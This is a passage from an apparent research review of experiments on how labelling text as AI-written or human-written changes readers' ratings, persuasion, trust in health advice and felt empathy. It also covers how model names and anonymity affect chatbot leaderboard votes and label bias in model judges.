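- **Humanising the AI.** Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the effect larger in one experiment. Two further experiments found no such change.
- **Human involvement.** In an experiment with 665 people, stories averaged 5.76 for appeal when the stated author was a person, 5.44 when it was an AI model and 5.32 when it was a person using an AI model.

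The results for aliens and humanised AI were each statistically significant the first time but then failed to replicate, even with hundreds or thousands of participants. Li's finding that AI editing harms stories but not essays comes from a single experiment, so it could also fail to replicate.

The labels may explain why Raj's results on human involvement seem to conflict with Li's milder results for AI editing. Raj's readers knew only that a person had used an AI model, not how much, so they may have assumed that the AI did most of the writing. Li's raters knew that ChatGPT had only edited a human draft.

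The last experiment used five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. The 1,572 readers gave the stories an average appeal rating of 4.94 when they believed a previous participant had written them and 4.58 when they believed AI had. The effect therefore doesn't depend on flaws in ChatGPT's prose, and better AI writing would not necessarily remove it.

The label may affect what people say more than what they do. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues let 864 participants give up a $0.10 bonus to read another piece, and the label did not significantly change how many did. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College who studied creative writing and willingness to pay, also questions whether people who say they favour human authors act on that preference.

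### Does AI-written work seem less authentic?

Raj and colleagues think the AI label lowers ratings because it makes writing seem less authentic. They base this on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case perceived authenticity. The experiment with the prize-winning stories is an example.

After adjusting for which story people read, the AI label lowered appeal by 0.393 points. It also lowered perceived authenticity by 0.473 points. Among people who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.681 more points of appeal. The estimated effect through authenticity is the product of the last two figures:

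−0.473 × 0.681 = −0.322

Authenticity statistically accounts for about 82% of the total effect, and the remaining −0.071 could be due to chance. Across the eight experiments that measured authenticity, *The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327, of which −0.292 (89%) went through authenticity.

Readers received the labels at random, so the experiment shows that the AI label lowered ratings of both authenticity and appeal. But the loss of authenticity may not have caused the loss of appeal, because how authentic a story seemed was not randomized. Readers might have called a story less authentic because they enjoyed it less. Or the label might have given them a worse overall impression of the story, which lowered both ratings.

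In the same analysis, other variables account for the label effect just as well as authenticity does. With the prize-winning stories, adjusting for how emotionally capable the author seemed reversed the label effect, leaving a positive effect of 0.214. In some of the other experiments, either how much effort seemed to have gone into the writing or how much readers liked the author could also account for the whole effect. These variables overlap, and mediation analysis cannot identify which of them, if any, is the cause.

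Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation because it accounted for the effect in every experiment that measured it, and it still predicted ratings after they adjusted for the other variables. This makes authenticity a better candidate than the rest, but repeating the analysis cannot rule out reverse causation, in which readers judge a text less authentic because they like it less. Authenticity is also close in meaning to the label itself. A reader who learns that a machine wrote a story about losing a parent may call it inauthentic because no one lived through it.

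The analysis is more informative when a candidate explanation fails. Zhu and colleagues suspected that "human ego" explained their results, because people don't want to give up their creative superiority to AI. But in two of Raj's experiments, how much readers felt their identity was threatened did not explain the label effect.

A better test would vary authenticity separately from whether the author is human or an AI. Some readers would be told that a human author drew on her own life, others that she wrote the same story to a publisher's formula, and others that an AI wrote it. If authenticity is what matters, telling readers about the formula should remove most of the human label's advantage over the AI label.

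### Penalty, premium or both?

| Experiment | Stated human author | Human label against no label | AI label against no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Gosline | Expert from a leading consulting firm | Small rise | No clear change |
| Li and colleagues | Crowd worker | No clear change | Fall for AI-drafted text |
| Zhu and colleagues | "Human Generated" | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |
| *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* | Human | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |
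| Raj and colleagues | Poet or earlier participant | No unlabelled group | No unlabelled group |

Genre does not convincingly explain why Zhang and Gosline's results differ from Li's. In Zhu's study, true labels shifted workers' choices by almost the same amount in all three tasks, including persuasive writing. Li found a penalty for both essays and stories, and Raj found no reliable difference between types of creative writing. Advertising could still be an exception. Few people expect an advertisement to be sincere, so if the authenticity explanation is right, learning that AI wrote one should lower its rating only slightly.

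Only Zhang and Gosline found that naming a human author raised ratings, possibly because they presented that author as an expert. They told raters that the copy came from a professional at one of the world's best consulting firms, while Li told raters that it came from a crowd worker.

Zhang and Gosline argue against this. Some of their raters knew from the start that top professionals and a state-of-the-art AI had written the copy, but not who had written which piece. These raters were no more satisfied with the human copy than raters who knew nothing about its source (average ratings were 4.80 and 4.93, respectively). But this comparison doesn't show what happens when a label credits a particular piece to an expert.

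Raj's first experiment offers weak evidence against the expertise explanation. It compared ChatGPT with "a poet", while the other experiments used an earlier participant as the human author. Its reported correlations correspond to a d of 0.14–0.18, depending on the rating, which is smaller than the pooled 0.24. However, that experiment also used different texts and an older model. A proper test would compare ratings of the same text when it is labelled "a person", labelled "a professional writer" or left unlabelled.

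Differences in study design best explain the disagreement, especially what raters who saw no label believed about the source. Li and colleagues told all their raters, including those who learned nothing about ChatGPT, that crowd workers had submitted the articles. Raters who learned nothing about ChatGPT probably assumed that a human had written each article. A human label would therefore change their ratings little, and nearly all of the label effect would appear as lower ratings for articles with an AI label. Zhang and Gosline told raters in their unlabelled condition nothing about the source, so a human label could raise ratings more.

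Zhang and Gosline's result depends on which group is the baseline. Raters who saw true labels rated the human copy about 0.22 points higher and GPT-4's copy about 0.12 points higher than raters who knew the possible sources but not which source each piece came from. Both labels seem to raise ratings in this comparison, but each group had only about 100 raters, and differences this small may be due to chance.

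Raj and colleagues' experiments cannot separate a penalty for AI authorship from a premium for human authorship, although the paper's title calls the effect a "penalty". They call their comparison group "blind", but its members believed that a person had written the text. The 6.2% effect is therefore the full gap between an AI label and a human label, and some of it could be a human premium. Separating the two would require a third group that saw no label and was asked afterwards who they thought had written the text.

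## What an AI label does to trust, persuasion and feeling understood

The experiments on labelled writing mostly measured how good people thought a text was. But a text can also persuade or comfort people, and a label that lowers its ratings may not change these effects. A reader might rate an article as less trustworthy after learning that AI wrote it but still end up agreeing with it.

### Persuasion

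*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist an argument when they know it came from AI. In June 2024, GPT-4o wrote messages of about 100 words supporting four positions, such as that college athletes should earn salaries and that geoengineering is too risky to consider. Each message cited evidence and quoted an expert, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They chose topics on which few people hold firm views, to leave room for persuasion.

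The 1,601 US participants rated their agreement with one position from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Each saw one of three randomly assigned labels, which attributed the information to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", attributed it to "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", or called it only "information". Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average. Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper gives the averages for each label.

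| Average, on scales of 0 to 100 | AI label | Human label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| Judged accuracy | 63.49 | 64.75 | 63.86 |
| Likelihood of sharing | 43.93 | 45.66 | 45.61 |

The AI label made no statistically significant difference to agreement compared with either the human label or no label. After adjusting for the policy and people's initial views, agreement was 1.04 points lower under the AI label than under the human label (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). It was 0.11 points higher under the AI label than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96).

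The study could have missed a small effect. Gallegos and colleagues designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. If the true difference were 1 point, a study this precise would detect it only about one time in five, and detecting it reliably would take about 11,000 people. The confidence interval also includes a loss of 2.89 points, more than a quarter of the rise under the human label. The results therefore rule out the possibility that the AI label cancels most of a message's influence, but it could still remove a quarter of it.

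Some participants may also have paid little attention to the label. Gallegos and colleagues report that 92.0% of those who saw an AI or human label believed it. But according to the preprint's appendix, participants passed the belief check if they named the stated author when asked or hadn't wondered about the author before the question. The 86 people who failed are about 8% of those who saw a label, so the 92.0% seems to include people who hadn't thought about who wrote the message.

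Excluding those 86 people widens the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.82 points, which is close to significant (p = 0.063). But 57 of the 86 had seen the human label and only 29 had seen the AI label. People who doubt that a human wrote a message may also be harder to persuade, so dropping more of them from the human-label group could have widened the gap artificially.

Older participants responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human label. The difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044), but it was the only clear result among the many subgroups that Gallegos and colleagues examined, so it needs to be replicated.

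Gallegos and colleagues argue that the comparison between an AI label and no label matters most for policy, because a law requiring AI labels would leave human writing unlabelled. But only 39% of the people in their study who saw no label thought a human had written the message, while 31% thought AI had and the rest were unsure. If readers came to expect a label on all AI text, they would probably assume that unlabelled text was human, and the comparison between the AI and human labels would become the more relevant one.

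The design also does not show how much of the 9.74 points came from persuasion, because everyone read a message and the second question reminded them of their first answer. Some people may have raised their rating because they guessed that the researchers expected a change, and they could have done this under any label.

Other experiments on persuasion have found mixed effects of the label. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations weakened belief in the theories, more so when people thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and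 colleagues cite research on conversations in which the label made no significant difference.

### Trust in medical advice

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found a clearer label effect when they asked people about trust. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked a question on a digital health platform and received an answer. The questions were about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them. The label credited them to a human physician, an AI or a physician working with AI.

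In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers from 1 to 7. They found the answers more reliable under the physician label than under the AI label (d = 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.43) and more empathic (d = 0.27, 0.12 to 0.42). Adding a physician to the AI label did not raise the ratings. Answers with this joint label, which was the accurate one, scored below those with the physician label by almost the same amounts, 0.29 for reliability and 0.26 for empathy.

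The label had no detectable effect on how easy people found the answers to understand. Reis and colleagues point out that people therefore didn't mark down everything about an answer when they saw "AI".

A second study replicated these results with 1,230 people, representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, who used 5-point scales. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). Neither study had an unlabelled group, so the differences in ratings could come from the AI label lowering them, the physician label raising them, or both.

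At the end of the second study, participants could click to save a link to the fictitious platform credited with the answers. Among people who had seen the physician label, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the joint label. These differences could easily be due to chance.

With 410 people in each group, the study could have missed a fall of about 6 percentage points in the share who saved the link, which is roughly a third of the share who saved it under the physician label. It is less likely to have missed an effect as large as the 0.31 standard deviations found for willingness. If the AI label had reduced people's inclination to save the link by that much, only about 12% would have saved it.

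This is some evidence that a label can lower people's ratings of a source without changing what they do. But the click measures interest in a tool, not willingness to follow its medical advice. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still be curious to try it.

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. The meta-analysis found that AI communicators were less effective than humans at changing people's intentions, but about as effective at changing their perceptions, attitudes and behavior. These comparisons may mix the effects of the label with the effects of the actual source.

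A preregistered experiment from 2026, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, broadly supports Reis and colleagues. Participants found advice more credible and more worth taking when it came from "a licensed human nurse" than from either of two AI sources. But the source mattered less than what the advice said. Participants placed more trust in recommendations that matched their intuitions, whatever the source.

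### Feeling heard

The label seems to matter more when people want sympathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a supportive reply and who people thought had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. These effects roughly cancelled out, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) summarises the study as finding that AI and human replies did equally well when labelled accurately.

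Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of the label by having AI write every response. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received a response that they were told came from a human or an AI. They rated the "human" responses as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading them.

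In one of these studies, 725 people wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either another participant or an AI was writing a reply. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations and ratings of "positivity resonance", a feeling of mutual warmth, energy and trust, by 0.43.

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) is a Stanford student's replication that has not been peer reviewed. Zhao used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed the answers of 272 people. The label effects were 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for positivity resonance. Their exact size is uncertain, partly because Zhao's text gives an empathy gap of 0.9 points out of 10 while the statistical output gives 0.7. But the result suggests that the label effect does not depend on the weaknesses of the model that Rubin and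 colleagues used.

The label mattered most for the emotional side of empathy. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from responses that emphasised sharing a person's feelings and caring about them. Zhao also found clear differences for sharing and caring, but not for whether the reply seemed to understand the person (p = 0.078).

People also acted on their preference for human empathy when *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) let them choose who would respond to them. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, reports four studies with 691 people, who chose a human in about 60% of trials. When they chose the AI, they rated its responses as better and said they felt more heard.

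This result seems more favourable to AI than Yin's, where AI and humans tied when the labels were accurate. But people who often choose an AI probably like AI more than average, and their ratings count more in the AI's score. Random assignment of sources, as in Yin's study, avoids this problem. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), finds the same mixed pattern across the literature: people rate AI text as more empathic than human text, rate any text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it, and still prefer human empathy.

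### Why would persuasion resist the label?

The table puts the main results on a common scale. The figures for Gallegos and colleagues are estimates based on the standard errors in their preprint.

| What people judged or reported | Experiment | Lead of the human label over the AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy of a reply to their own experience | Rubin and colleagues, one study | 0.34 |
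| Reliability of medical advice | Reis and colleagues, first study | 0.28 |
| Empathy of medical advice | Reis and colleagues, first study | 0.27 |
| Ease of understanding medical advice | Reis and colleagues, first study | No clear difference |
| Accuracy of a policy message | Gallegos and colleagues | About 0.07, compatible with zero |
| Change in agreement with a policy | Gallegos and colleagues | About 0.06, compatible with zero |

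Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label had little effect on how persuasive their messages were because facts and logic tend to persuade people whoever presents them. Readers may be able to weigh such arguments for themselves. If so, the label should matter more when a text gives them fewer facts or arguments to weigh.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 US and UK participants. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI wrote them.

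AI labels may matter even more for pictures than for text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph of a flooded street is the evidence for the flood, so someone who learns that AI made it loses their reason to believe in the flood. An argument for paying college athletes gives reasons that readers can still weigh after learning that AI wrote it.

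The wording of the labels could also explain the contrast. Gallegos's participants read about an "expert AI model", which may sound as authoritative as a policy expert, whereas Altay and Gilardi's participants saw headlines marked as AI-generated. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing policy messages with and without supporting evidence, and testing each version under both a plain AI label and an "expert AI" label.

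Empathy may work differently because its value depends on the sender. If a friend stays up late to write a kind message, the message is evidence that the friend cares, but the same words from a chatbot are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes two versions of this idea: people value empathy because it takes the other person time and effort, and because it builds a relationship they can rely on later. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to feel or care, and that these abilities make social support effective.

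Rubin's results fit this explanation well. The label most influenced expressions of shared feeling and care, which mean little if the writer doesn't have those feelings. People who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a response labeled human also found it less empathic. Zhao found no significant effect of such suspicions, but the sample was much smaller.

The explanation also implies that an AI label should make a reply less comforting, if comfort depends on the sender's concern. Rubin's participants did report feeling worse after responses they attributed to AI. But putting an experience into words may help regardless of who replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes research in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their emotions whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

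Finally, trust ratings may partly reflect what people think of the source. Most people can't check advice about a colonoscopy, but they know that a doctor has a licence and years of training. When they rate the advice's reliability, they can reasonably rely on what they know about doctors and chatbots. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 people rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the physician used AI, even for administration. Administrative use lowered the average empathy rating from 4.00 to 3.80, although it is little evidence of how a doctor treats patients.

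The existing data can partly separate these explanations. Ratings for ease of understanding stayed stable, which is evidence against a general dislike of anything with an AI label. People's own emotions changed, which suggests that the lower empathy ratings reflect more than their views about machines. But the emotions were self-reported too, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

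It is harder to tell whether the label has little effect on persuasion because people judge arguments on their content, or because trust ratings exaggerate how much people discount AI. Only Gallegos's experiment measured both a judgment of the text (its accuracy) and a change in belief, and the label had little effect on either. If the accuracy ratings simply reflected people's opinion of the source, the AI label should have lowered them, unless people trusted an expert AI model as much as a human expert. The contrast between trust and persuasion comes from comparing different experiments, which used different topics, labels and participants.

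Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same medical advice under different labels and measuring their beliefs about the treatment before and after. They could also ask how reliable and caring the advice seemed, and later check whether people acted on it. If the label lowered the reliability rating but changed neither beliefs nor behaviour, the rating would mostly reflect people's opinion of the source.

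### The question on the rating form

The choice of question can decide whether a label appears to matter. Reis and colleagues found no label effect on how easy the advice was to understand, but an effect of 0.28 standard deviations on how reliable it seemed. Averaging the effects on ease of understanding, reliability and empathy gives about 0.2, and adding a second empathy question would change that average.

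Raters comparing two answers each decide for themselves how much clarity, trustworthiness and warmth should count. They probably focus on clarity when the prompt is a request for help with a spreadsheet, and on warmth when it is a message about a bereavement. The label had little effect on ratings of clarity in Reis's studies, but it affected ratings of warmth in both Reis's and Rubin's. A developer who shows the author's name could therefore get nearly undistorted preferences on the first kind of prompt and biased ones on the second, even with the same raters answering the same question.

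## How users rate a model when told which model it is

The experiments so far compared a human label with an AI label. Every answer on a chatbot leaderboard comes from an AI, but the model's name could still distort the ranking. Someone who knows that an answer comes from GPT-5 may expect it to be good before reading it.

Researchers have studied model names much less than the contrast between human and AI authors. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They conclude in the abstract that users' evaluations, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". The experiment gives good evidence that a description changes what people expect of a model, but much weaker evidence about leaderboards.

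### One model described as another

Morabito and colleagues gave each of 162 US crowd workers a chatbot that ran on one of six models. They used a bottom, a middle and a top model from both OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4).

Before using the chatbot, participants saw a web page describing a model from the same family as the chatbot's model, but not always the one they would use. The page gave the model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends). It also scored the model from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the others in its family. Participants had to pass a three-item check on the description to continue.

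The experiment paired every real model with every description in its family. Each of the 18 combinations had nine participants. Participants were "oversold" if the page described a stronger model than the one they used, "undersold" if it described a weaker one, and "matched" if it was truthful.

| Number of people | Read about top / middle / bottom model | Used top / middle / bottom model |
|---|---|---|
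| Oversold (54) | 36 / 18 / 0 | 0 / 18 / 36 |
| Matched (54) | 18 / 18 / 18 | 18 / 18 / 18 |
| Undersold (54) | 0 / 18 / 36 | 36 / 18 / 0 |

The oversold group therefore read about better models than the undersold group but used worse ones. Any difference between the groups after use could come from the description, the real model or both.

Every participant did three tasks with the chatbot, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to recreate a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Before and after the tasks, they rated the chatbot's intelligence from 1 to 7, and its usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5.

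### Expectations before the first prompt

Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, the matched group at 5.33 and the undersold group at 4.79. The oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.67 points, or 0.66 standard deviations (p = 0.0009). They differed less in their ratings of usefulness and ease of use, which averaged 4.21 and 3.96 (d = 0.43, p = 0.029). These effects did not clearly vary with how often people used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them.

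The 0.67 points understate how much the description mattered, because a third of each group read about a middle model. Write T for the average rating among people who read about a top model, M for a middle model and B for a bottom model. The gap is then

(2T + M)/3 − (2B + M)/3 = 2(T − B)/3

Setting this equal to 0.67 gives a difference of about 1 point between the top and bottom descriptions, or about one standard deviation. That is more than three times the effect of the physician label on the perceived reliability of medical advice in Reis's first study. But Reis's participants had an answer to read, while Morabito's had only the description when they gave their first ratings. Because the description included a score for reasoning, those ratings may largely repeat what participants had read in it.

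Before anyone had used the chatbot, the undersold group's expectations were 0.54 points below the matched group's, and the oversold group's were 0.13 points above. The difference in size between these gaps can only be chance, so it isn't evidence that a weak description lowers expectations more than a strong one raises them. Only the descriptions could matter at that point, and the matched group's mix of descriptions was exactly halfway between those of the other two groups, so the gaps would be equal with enough participants.

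According to the paper's description of its procedure, participants gave their first ratings before seeing the web page. If so, the page could not have caused any of these differences. The description is probably an error, because the abstract and results both place the page first, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand experiments.

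### Does the description still matter after use?

After the three tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. The matched group, which was given a truthful description, also lowered its ratings slightly. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. They don't report the average ratings after use or a significance test of the remaining gap, so readers can't tell how large the gap was or whether it could be due to chance.

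A remaining gap would be stronger evidence that the descriptions affected ratings than it first appears, because the undersold group had used better models. If people had noticed the difference in quality and forgotten the descriptions, this group should have given higher ratings.

The paper also reports that, for the same real model, ratings fell further when the description was more flattering. A flattering description raises the first rating, so the fall would be just as large if people then forgot the description completely. The larger fall is therefore not evidence that descriptions have a lasting effect. It would be better to compare final ratings of the same model under different descriptions. With nine people per combination, the ratings of GPT-5 described as GPT-5 and as GPT-3.5 would have to differ by about a full point to be statistically significant. Pooling all six models would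 give a more precise estimate.

### What changed people's minds

Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's ratings. They report standardised coefficients (β), which show how many standard deviations the change in rating moves when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
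|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence at doing the tasks with the chatbot | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's impressions of a model depend on the experience of using it rather than on what it helps them produce. But their result for expectations is close to true by definition. Participants first rated statements like "I think that I will find this chatbot useful" and later "I found this chatbot useful". The difference between the two ratings measures whether the chatbot met expectations, so it should correlate with answers to a direct question about the same thing. They reply that the two measures use different scales at different times, which makes the measures less redundant, but a strong correlation is still unsurprising.

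The null result for quality may come from a poor measure of quality. GPT-5, itself one of the six models, scored the finished work. Its scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three human raters for images, but at only 0.17 for the job messages and 0.16 for the acronyms. The human raters didn't agree much with one another either. A participant who found an acronym hilarious might reasonably think better of the chatbot, even if GPT-5 gave it a low score. The images were also a weak test of the assigned model because a separate system, DALL-E 3, drew all of them.

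Even with this noisy measure, each step up in the real model raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the description, from undersold to matched to oversold, went with a rise of 0.14, which could be due to chance (p = 0.276). The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.11 to 0.38, so the description may have had no effect on quality, or an effect nearly as large as that of a step up in the real model.

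There is good reason to expect a small effect. Morabito and colleagues point out that a chatbot writes the message whatever the user thinks of it. Distrust can still make people reject good advice.

The paper also claims that descriptions changed how people worked. On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages in quick succession, while the undersold group wrote longer prompts that built more on the chatbot's suggestions. But these comparisons don't adjust for the real model, and the oversold group had the weaker models. Its members may have sent short messages because the suggestions were poor rather than because of the description. For example, one low-scoring entry for BLMPF was "Boat Lamp Milk Pen Flower".

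The same problem affects the finding that the undersold group was more likely to say the chatbot had exceeded expectations on this task (p = 0.013). This is one of six similar comparisons, and the paper doesn't correct its p-values for multiple tests. After a simple correction, neither this result nor the initial gap in usefulness would be statistically significant, but the initial gap in perceived intelligence would be.

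### From ratings of a tool to rankings of models

Unlike leaderboard voters, who choose between two answers, participants in the experiment rated one chatbot after a session of work. The descriptions always stayed within a model family, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer an answer because it carries Anthropic's name rather than OpenAI's. The strongest models in the experiment date from 2025, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 is much wider than the gaps between rivals at the top of a current leaderboard. Labels change more votes in a close contest, but rivals with similar reputations would also create more similar expectations.

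Morabito and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in the abstract, recommending that any evaluation relying on users' judgments either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. Their example, the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, already hides it, so the results are more relevant to ratings of products whose names users can see, such as customer satisfaction surveys or ratings inside a chat app.

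### How voting sites hide the name

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has kept models anonymous since its launch, announced in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain the procedure in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The site picks two models, and both answer any prompt the user writes. The user can keep chatting before choosing a winner, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting.

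A model can reveal its identity in an answer. Chiang and colleagues therefore filter out conversations that contain the names of models or companies, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". The filter can't catch a model that users recognise by its style. It may also remove harmless conversations, such as one about OpenAI's history.

Users can often learn a model's name by asking it. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers asked models on Chatbot Arena who they were while collecting a sample of the site's comparisons. They identified 64 unreleased models from 10 providers this way but could not identify another 14. They also asked so that their own votes would not affect the ranking, because the site discards votes cast after a model reveals its identity.

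Arena's *FAQ* describes similar rules today. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, and the site draws new models after each vote, so learning the names of the last two doesn't identify the next two. In "Side by Side" mode, users choose two named models to compare. Arena collects these votes for research but leaves them out of the public leaderboard. In "Direct" mode, people chat with one named model and do not vote.

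Unreleased models appear under codenames, so users may not learn who made them even after voting. Under the *Leaderboard Policy* of LMArena (the site's previous name), if such a model later becomes public, its score stays preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) also hid the models' names until after each choice. In the study, 678 advertising and marketing professionals compared 11,012 pairs of ideas from 16 models. The interface randomised which idea in each pair came first.

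Voters probably wonder which model wrote each answer, and showing the names after the vote rewards them by telling them. It also gives regular voters a chance to learn each model's style. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, so a few people who can recognise models could noticeably influence the results.

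### Expectations without names

Hiding models' names doesn't remove all expectations, because people also form expectations about AI in general. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 anonymous votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only models with fixed versions, so that a change in how voters judged a pair of models was unlikely to come from an update to either one.

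Voters became harsher over time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Chen and colleagues also found the trend when they compared voters with their own earlier votes, so it didn't come only from harsher people joining the site.

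Yet voters who picked a winner became no more or less likely to pick the stronger model. In 2024, the stronger model's share of these votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The share fell in the first months of the data, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, so the evidence that it was stable is strongest from December 2023 onwards.

Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's standards. Their data don't record which other AI systems voters had used, and the models on the site improved at an almost steady rate, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months could also explain the trend. But their explanation fits the difference between the two kinds of verdict. Higher expectations of AI in general make both answers look worse, which affects whether voters find either one good enough much more than which one they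 prefer.

Morabito's participants scored a single chatbot, which is closer to voting "both are bad" than to choosing between two answers. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how much expectations distort an anonymous ranking. Votes on named models would lack the protection of anonymity, because the two names could create different expectations.

### No published comparison of named and anonymous votes

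No published study appears to compare how people vote on the same models with and without names. The closest evidence comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used models as judges. Their preference for their own answers changed only slightly when they could see which model had written each answer.

A comparison of Arena's Side by Side votes with its anonymous votes would be hard to interpret. Side by Side users choose which models to compare, and may choose them for tasks where they already expect one to win. A difference between the two sets of votes could therefore come from the prompts or the people rather than the names. Arena could avoid this problem by randomly showing the names before some of the ordinary votes.

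Model names would not need a large effect on votes to change a ranking. In Bhat and colleagues' data, the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. In Haverals and Martin's study, swapping the human and AI labels shifted readers' choices by 13.7 percentage points. Nobody knows whether model names have an effect that large, but a shift of that size towards the bottom model would put it ahead of the top one.

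## The same label experiments run on people and on language models

Developers increasingly use model judges in place of human raters, so it matters whether authorship labels influence models or people more. Three teams gave people and models the same texts under the same labels and got different results. Haverals and Martin found that models were far more biased than people when choosing between literary passages. Sun and colleagues found that both people and models trusted health answers more under a human label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues found that people judged bad reasoning much less harshly under a human label, while models hardly changed their ratings.

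### Choosing the better imitation of a style

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one trivial story in 99 styles. A man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger and later gets a friend's advice about his clothes. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney dialect and one without the letter "e". They had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles, using prompts as short as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version".

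The judges picked which of the two passages better matched the style. The 556 people judged five pairs each. Thirteen models judged all 30 pairs three times under each labelling condition. In a follow-up, 14 models each wrote one version of each of the 30 exercises, and each model compared all 420 versions with Queneau's.

| Share choosing the AI-written passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias |
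|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's passages | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The models' attribution bias was 2.5 times as large as the people's. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered the AI-written passages' share by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models. Swapped labels raised it by 6.2 points among people and 14.7 among models. As in Zhu's experiment, these changes could come from a penalty for the AI label, a premium for the human label, or both.

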